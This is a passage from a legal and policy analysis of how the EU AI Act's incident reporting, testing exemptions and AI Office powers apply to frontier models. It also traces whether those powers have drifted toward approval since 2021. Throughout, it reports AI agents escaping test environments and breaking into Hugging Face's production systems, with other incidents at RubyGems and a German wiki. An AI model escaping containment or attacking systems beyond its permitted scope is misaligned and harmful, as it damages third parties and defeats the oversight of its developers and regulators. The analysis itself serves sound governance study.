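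The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025, with guidance on what to include. But as Freshfields points out, its more detailed draft guidance on what counts as a serious incident applies only to high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes the duty in Article 55(1)(c).

This leaves providers a good deal of room to decide that an incident was not serious. The agents on the German wiki stole nothing and caused no harm that anyone has been able to measure, so The Next Web found no deadline in the Code that clearly applied. The RubyGems incident is similar if OpenAI's account is right. If the researchers are right, it was an attempted attack, which the Act's definition does not clearly cover. Soares's claim that the Act required a report on RubyGems is stronger than the wording supports. Euractiv's conclusion that OpenAI seems to be interpreting the duty rather narrowly is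 safer.

### Why Hugging Face may have been a lucky case

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but might not require companies to report future incidents. This is plausible because two facts of the case could easily have been different.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, took part in the break-in alongside a research model. According to DW, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 earlier in July, too late for the grace period given to older models. If Europeans could already use GPT-5.6 Sol when the break-in happened, OpenAI was its provider and had to report any serious incident involving it to the AI Office. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it had never placed that model on any market.

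The other is that the agents succeeded in getting into a real company's production systems, which is a cybersecurity breach under the Code and arguably serious harm to property under the Act. If Hugging Face had blocked them at the first step, the models would still have escaped the test and tried to break in, but OpenAI would probably have had nothing to report.

California seems to share the second problem. State officials said that the Hugging Face incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. GovAI recommends that both jurisdictions extend their rules to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the worst cases, which the EU rules do not require, and pilot schemes that give legal protection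 to companies that report early and candidly.

### The exemptions for research and testing

A company could rely on two exemptions in the Act after a test escape. Article 2(6) has no time limit and excludes models that a company has developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity, but only until the model is on the market or in service.

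The word "sole" makes the exemption in Article 2(6) hard for a commercial developer to use. The exemption fits well when a university trains a model to study how models learn. OpenAI's research model may have answered scientific questions, but if the company also used it to improve products it sells, research was not its only purpose. Pistillo treats this exemption as one of the more complex objections to applying the Act to models that companies use internally.

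Article 2(8) is the better defence, since finding out how well an unreleased model can hack is plainly testing. Küsters, of the think tank cep, concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably falls outside the reporting duty for this reason. Küsters considers the gap structural, because companies carry out their most demanding tests before release, and contrasts this with aviation, where independent accident investigators also cover test flights. But the conclusion treats the model as unreleased, and so leaves out GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the incident.

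Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, reaches a similar conclusion from the Act's definitions. It argues that an escaped research model is not legally a general-purpose model and that the laboratory is not a provider. It predicts that lawmakers will respond by creating a category of "quasi-provider" with duties during training and testing.

Experts still disagree about what the AI Office can do about a model before its release, as Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares.

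### The case for applying the Act anyway

The Commission told Soares that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 55 partly supports this, because it requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. If a company sells a model that escaped during testing, officials could later ask how the company had assessed that risk. But if the company never sells the model, it is hard to say who the "provider" was.

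Another argument relies on the last sentence of Article 2(8), which excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. An agent that breaks into Hugging Face is operating in the real world, even if its developer did not intend it to. Uuk told MLex (2026) that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment.

That is attractive as policy, but it fits poorly with the Act's definition of real-world testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather reliable data. OpenAI was running a laboratory test that went wrong. A court could still decide that the exemption protects only what happens inside the laboratory, and that an agent attacking a stranger's servers is no longer part of any test. But it would be basing that decision on the purpose of the exemption, not on the definition.

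The Commission also told MLex that internal use of a model, including the kind of testing that OpenAI and Anthropic did, might count as placing it on the market. It plans to decide case by case. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the Commission's guidelines cover internal processes that are essential to providing a service to others, which gives this interpretation some basis.

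The guidelines apply more clearly to some internal uses than to others. If a company's engineers use an unreleased model to write much of the code for its European chatbot, the model is arguably essential to a service that Europeans use. A model used only in hacking tests isn't essential to any such service, and treating the test itself as a form of supply would leave little of the exemption in Article 2(8). Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that case-by-case assessment "is not enough for legal certainty" and that the law would need updating if the exemption turned out to be broad.

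The Commission's most promising route is through the models that OpenAI and Anthropic already sell in the EU, rather than the unreleased model. Both companies must assess the risks of cyberattacks and loss of control from the models they sell there. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If a model already on sale breaks out of a test and attacks a company, officials can ask whether its provider foresaw this and, if so, why the safeguards failed.

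OpenAI can reasonably reply that it ran the test with reduced safeguards, as companies must to learn the worst a model can do, so the result is weak evidence about the version customers use. But Article 55 also requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A test environment that the model can leave on its own is hard to call adequate, whether or not the model's safeguards were on. This argument would hold even if a court accepted that the research model itself was exempt.

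### The facts that decide it

Much depends on what the Commission learns from the companies' replies. The most important fact is whether the model that escaped, or another version of it, was on the EU market at the time:

| The model that escaped | Does the reporting duty apply? | What the company could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| A model already on sale in the EU | Yes | Whether the harm was serious |
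| An unreleased version from the same pre-training run as a model on sale | Yes, in the Commission's view | Whether the two are really one model |
| A new model that the company plans to release | Unsettled | Whether duties during development override the testing exemption |
| A new model that staff use to build or run products for Europeans | Unsettled, but the Commission has a fair case | Whether such use places the model on the market |
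| A model used only for experiments | Probably not | Little, unless a court limits the exemption to the laboratory |

GPT-5.6 Sol belongs in the first row if its European launch came before the break-in. If the test began before the launch, OpenAI could still claim the exemption for the days before the launch, but not for what the model did afterwards. The research model could belong in any of the other rows, depending on how OpenAI trained it and what else its staff used it for. For Anthropic, officials need to know which Claude model was under test and whether Europeans could already use it or another version of it.

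The Act's definition of a serious incident includes incidents that an AI system leads to indirectly. This would make it difficult for OpenAI to argue that GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model, did not cause the harm, even if the research model did most of the hacking and GPT-5.6 Sol only helped.

The duty to report depends less on where the victims were than the Commission's questions might suggest. Most of the outcomes in Article 3(49) are not limited to Europe, so a provider with a model on the EU market might have to report an attack on an American company. But damage in the EU would make it easier for the Commission to justify proceedings and to show a systemic risk, which by definition has a significant impact on the EU market.

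### What the AI Office would see before release

The practical difference is clearest for the company that finishes training its 400-billion-parameter model on 5 May 2027 and releases it on 1 July. Suppose the model escapes from a test on 20 May and breaks into a hospital's billing system, and the company finds out that day.

If the reporting duty applies during development, the AI Office should hear about the incident by 25 May, the Code's deadline for cybersecurity breaches. It would then have more than five weeks before the launch to ask questions, propose safeguards or start an evaluation. If the testing exemption applies, the Office may first learn of the incident from the Model Report on 1 July, when customers can already use the model. The company could release the model without the Office's consent in either case, but officials would have a realistic chance to object only if the duty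 applies during development.

The exemption could keep the AI Office from learning anything about a model that a company uses only internally. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes internal deployment as making a model available only within the company that developed it, and considers automated AI research one of its most consequential uses. A company might use such a model for months to design its successors. If it has no plan to sell the model in the EU, it arguably does not have to notify the Commission under Article 52, and on the narrow reading it would not have to report the model's accidents either.

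If the Commission won on this point, it would gain information but not much control. The power to withdraw a model from the market achieves little when only the company can use the model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can also say they have shut down the model and moved to another. Pandit wants regulators to specify which safeguards they could demand instead, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem.

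Even under a clear duty to report, a company could only report incidents it had noticed. Hugging Face detected the break-in on its own systems before it knew that OpenAI was responsible, and outside researchers found the incidents at RubyGems and the German wiki. Küsters wants the Commission to clarify, through the Code or guidance on Article 55, how companies should report incidents from tests before release. That would help with incidents that companies know about, but the AI Office would still have to rely on victims, researchers and whistleblowers for the rest.

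## Whether the powers have moved towards approval since 2021

Some opponents of AI regulation worry more about what governments will later do with the information they collect than about the collection itself. They expect that a government that sees every new model will eventually want a veto over releases. The EU is a useful test of this slippery-slope objection because it has published several versions of its rules for AI models since 2021.

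### The objection and what would support it

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, bases the objection on China's experience. It argues that China's algorithm registry and safety reviews began as a light requirement that companies met after launch, but became licensing when regulators started withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and politics. The institute fears the same could happen in Washington, because an administration that can block a company's revenue can extract concessions.

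The United States provides a closer example from the summer of 2026. A White House executive order set up voluntary evaluations of the most capable models and ruled out being read as a licensing regime, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts that the government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models ten days after the order. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request. It launched the model widely only after the administration agreed, which the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes as government approval in practice.

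In the American case, a veto followed access within days, but this doesn't show that access caused it. The government blocked Anthropic's models with export controls it already had before it asked for previews. In Britain, access has not led to a veto. thezvi points out in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that companies still voluntarily give access to Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, because they find its tests useful.

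Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* defines approval regulation as a minimum set of experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on them. If the objection holds for the EU, the rules should be moving towards such a licence, and officials should be asking for more control because of what they have learned from companies. The objection would be weaker if lawmakers had already granted the power to stop a model before officials learned anything from companies, or if the calls for a veto came mainly from people reacting to accidents.

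### From no rules for models to a power of withdrawal

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. It regulated AI by its use, so a company that sold a hiring tool had duties, but the developer of the model inside it usually had none. The proposal already required an assessment before sale for high-risk systems, including an outside assessment for some biometric ones. The EU planned something close to approval for a few uses of AI before it planned any supervision of models.

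OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made it hard to leave models out. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted for duties on every provider of a foundation model, its term for a model trained on broad data that can serve many purposes. Before release, the provider would have had to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks, and document those it could not remove;
- test the model with the help of independent experts;
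- register the model in an EU database.

These duties would have covered more companies than today's law, which requires a risk assessment and a notice only for models with systemic risk. But providers would still have judged their own compliance and could have released their models without an official's approval.

Within weeks, European executives objected in the *Open Letter EU AI Act*, which asked decision-makers to revise the text and agree on more proportionate legislation. In November, the governments of France, Germany and Italy went further in a joint paper, proposing that the Act regulate uses of AI and leave foundation models to "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish model cards, which briefly describe a model's abilities and limits, and would face no sanctions at first. Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, both young developers,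 had lobbied against binding rules.

Negotiators settled the dispute in December 2023. They limited the heaviest duties to the most capable models and left much of the detail to a code of practice, which moved the text towards the three governments' position. But they made the duties binding, and the Act that followed let the Commission demand documents, test a model and have it withdrawn.

This history does not fit the slippery-slope objection well. Lawmakers gave the AI Office the right to information and the power to remove a model in the same law, before any company had sent it a notice. They were reacting to ChatGPT and its successors, which anyone could try. They also chose the August 2026 enforcement date two years in advance, so it was a coincidence that the powers took effect 12 days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

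### Drafting the Code of Practice

Three drafts of the Code appeared between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final version followed in July. One of the main disputes was over which risks companies had to assess. The third draft required companies to assess four kinds of risk and moved others, such as risks to fundamental rights, to an optional list.

Benifei and Artigas (2025), who had led the negotiations on the Act for the Parliament and the Council, objected to the draft in a letter to Virkkunen, signed with other negotiators. They argued that the draft had made assessing and mitigating some risks voluntary, although the Act required it, and urged her to reject any Code that did not reflect this requirement. The final version kept the list of four risks that every signatory must assess, but partly met their objection by also requiring signatories to look for others.

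The American government wanted weaker rules. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation of AI at a summit in Paris in February 2025, and the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission in April to oppose the Code. In July, more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the Act, including its duties for general-purpose models. The Commission refused, and those duties began on schedule a month later. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) raised the question of how regulators can handle lobbying by some of the world's most powerful corporations, and called for the AI Office to share what it had learned with regulators elsewhere.

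The arguments over the drafts were about what companies had to examine and report. None of the drafts required companies to get the AI Office's consent before releasing a model.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025 to make the Act easier to apply. In EDRi's *Open Letter* (2026), 41 organisations and experts asked lawmakers to reject the proposal, arguing that it went well beyond the technical changes it was supposed to make.

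German Chancellor Friedrich Merz wanted deeper cuts and called the EU's rules a "corset" on industrial AI, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. Centre-right members of the Parliament, backed by Germany, pushed to let products such as machinery and medical devices follow their own sector's law instead of the AI Act. They succeeded on machinery but not on medical devices.

The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), narrowed or postponed several duties for AI systems. It did not change model providers' duties or the Commission's powers to request information about a model, test it or have it withdrawn.

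The regulation did strengthen the AI Office's control over AI systems. Under the 2024 Act, the Office could already supervise a system if its provider also developed the underlying model. The regulation made the Office the only supervisor of such systems, and of systems built on a model from another company in the same group. For example, the Office supervises ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models, while national authorities generally supervise a French start-up's tutoring app that runs on an OpenAI model. There are exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure, the courts, and systems that banks, police forces or border authorities provide.

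The regulation also covers systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. According to Uuk, this gives the AI Office a second basis for supervising ChatGPT, which the Commission has designated a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act.

The Office's powers over these systems are now clearer and stronger than its powers over the models inside them:

| What the AI Office or Commission can do | To the provider of a model | To the provider of a chatbot built on its own model |
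|---|---|---|
| Search the company's premises in the EU | No | Yes, with a judge's permission where national law requires it |
| Impose daily penalties until the company complies | No clear power | Yes, up to 5% of average daily income or turnover |
| Fine the company for breaking a binding commitment | Unclear | Yes |
| Remove the product from the market | By a request, with a fine for refusal | By an order, with daily penalties for refusal |

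Officials may use what they collect only for the purposes of the AI Act, which include enforcing the rules for models. A search of a company's Dublin office over its chatbot might therefore also produce evidence about the model. The company could challenge the search if the chatbot was only a pretext.

These powers are useful only where the Act sets rules for a chatbot. The high-risk requirements do not apply yet, so for now the Office mainly enforces transparency rules and the Act's list of banned practices. The Omnibus added to that list. Since 2 December 2026, a company may not put an AI system on the market if people can foreseeably use it to make sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the company has taken reasonable measures to prevent this. The ban followed an outcry over such images made with xAI's chatbot Grok. The rule is strong, but the company decides for itself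 whether its safeguards are good enough to launch.

### Assessment before sale

The high-risk systems that the AI Office will have to assess before sale, mainly biometric ones, already needed an outside assessment. The Omnibus changed who is responsible for that assessment.

The final text of the Omnibus also requires the Commission to delegate the assessments to notified bodies. The November 2025 proposal, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026), would have had the Commission carry them out itself, with the option of delegating them. Under the final text, the provider pays the notified body directly, and the Commission can withdraw the work from a body that does it badly.

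Suppose the company with the 400-billion-parameter model also builds a face recognition service on it. Once the high-risk rules apply, the company will need a positive assessment before selling that service. It will not need one to offer the model itself or an ordinary chatbot built on it.

The proposal would also have let the Commission define the AI Office's enforcement powers over these systems through an implementing act. Lawmakers instead wrote the powers and limits on them into the regulation, evidently because they did not want the Commission to decide the extent of its own powers.

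### Demands for tougher enforcement

The incidents of 2026 increased the pressure on the Commission to use its powers. Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said after the Hugging Face break-in that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. In September, von der Leyen called for pacing the development of the most advanced models (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026).

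But the New York Times reported later that month that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to propose stricter rules. They feared that such rules would hurt the EU economically and geopolitically if other countries did not follow. The US government opposed international regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation. Virkkunen replied that good regulation builds the trust that innovation needs, and promised to keep seeking a global agreement.

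Two open letters asked the Commission to enforce the existing law. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and several members of the European Parliament signed the earlier one, which called for full use of the powers over models with systemic risk, according to CERNAI, a research centre in Pavia.

The second letter, in November 2026, went to the leaders of the member states. Three organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote it, and Russell and two members of the Parliament joined them. Uuk summarises its main requests:

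- The Commission should follow up its requests for information with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.
- The EU should build the capacity to verify what companies tell it, such as how much computation they used and how their models performed in tests.
- The EU should support an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed.

The second request addresses a weakness, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Better verification would also make it easier for the Commission to use its power to withdraw a model, because it would have stronger evidence to defend the withdrawal in court.

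None of these three requests is for a veto, although Farrell of Pour Demain favours one. The letter concentrates on powers the Commission already has.

Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that access is necessary but not enough, because companies still decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make companies disclose these choices without telling them how to choose. This would give officials more to question in a Model Report, but no say in whether the model is released.

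### What the Commission can change without a new law

The Commission can strengthen parts of the regime itself, but it cannot introduce approval for models:

| Possible change | Who can make it |
|---|---|
| Require official consent before a company releases a model | The Parliament and the Council, through a new law |
| Remove the exemption for testing before release | The Parliament and the Council, through a new law |
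| Change the 10^25 threshold or the criteria for designation | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects |
| Require outside assessment for more high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects |
| Ask companies to send Model Reports earlier | The Code's drafters, but only for companies that sign |

The Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object to a change of this kind, and either can extend the period by another three.

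The fourth change in the table would bring the Commission closest to a power of approval without new legislation. If the Commission required outside assessment for hiring tools, it would also become responsible for assessing the hiring tools that companies build on their own models. A company could not sell such a tool until a notified body acting for the Commission had passed it. The company could still sell the model itself to other companies, including those that make hiring tools.

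An earlier deadline for Model Reports would affect models directly. If a revised Code required the report 30 days before release, officials would have time to read it and object, much as they would under a notification regime with a waiting period. However, a company that disliked the change could leave the Code, and the Omnibus made it harder to bind such companies. It removed the Commission's power under the 2024 Act to approve a code through an implementing act and give it general validity across the EU.

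If the Commission finds the Code inadequate, Article 56(9) lets it write common rules on how to carry out the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Such rules could specify what a risk assessment must contain, but they could hardly turn the duty to assess a model into a duty to get approval for it.

The Act requires the Commission to evaluate by 2 August 2028 whether the AI Office has sufficient powers and resources. Lawmakers can change those powers sooner. They took over three years to adopt the original Act, but less than eight months to adopt the Omnibus.

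### Whether one step led to the next

Since 2021, officials have gained far more information about models, but most of their power to stop one dates from the original Act. Duties have been both weakened and strengthened. The December 2023 deal covered fewer models than the Parliament had wanted, while the final Code restored some of what its third draft had weakened.

The best evidence for the slippery-slope objection is the July 2026 rule on interim measures, which lets the Commission urgently block a model and may exceed what the Act allows. The Commission adopted it after a year of receiving documents from companies. But it had published nearly the same clause in March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and before the test escapes became public. No public record links the clause to anything officials read in companies' filings. The rule also leaves companies free to release a model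 if the Commission does nothing.

Most calls for a veto have come from outside the AI Office, and events explain them better than access to models does. Farrell argued for authorisation after an episode in which European officials could not see the model at all. Castro (2026) reports in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that concerns about Mythos also renewed calls in Washington for government review before release. Castro considers the concerns legitimate but approval the wrong response.

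Proponents of the objection could answer that the causes matter less than the result. An AI Office with testers, detailed reports and a secure filing system could run an approval regime much sooner than an office that had to start from nothing, so the next serious incident might lead to such a regime. This is plausible, and people who helped to shape the European and British approaches have said that an American framework would be just the start (Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* (2026)). But the same preparation makes the present rules work better, which weakens the case for replacing them. A licensing requirement for models would also still need a majority in the Parliament and the support of most member states, several of which have spent the past three years trying to narrow the Act.

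Informal approval would not need a vote. OpenAI held back the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the request of American officials, and the public knew because the company announced it. An EU official worried by a Model Report could make the same request in a private dialogue, and if the company agreed, customers might see only a later launch date.
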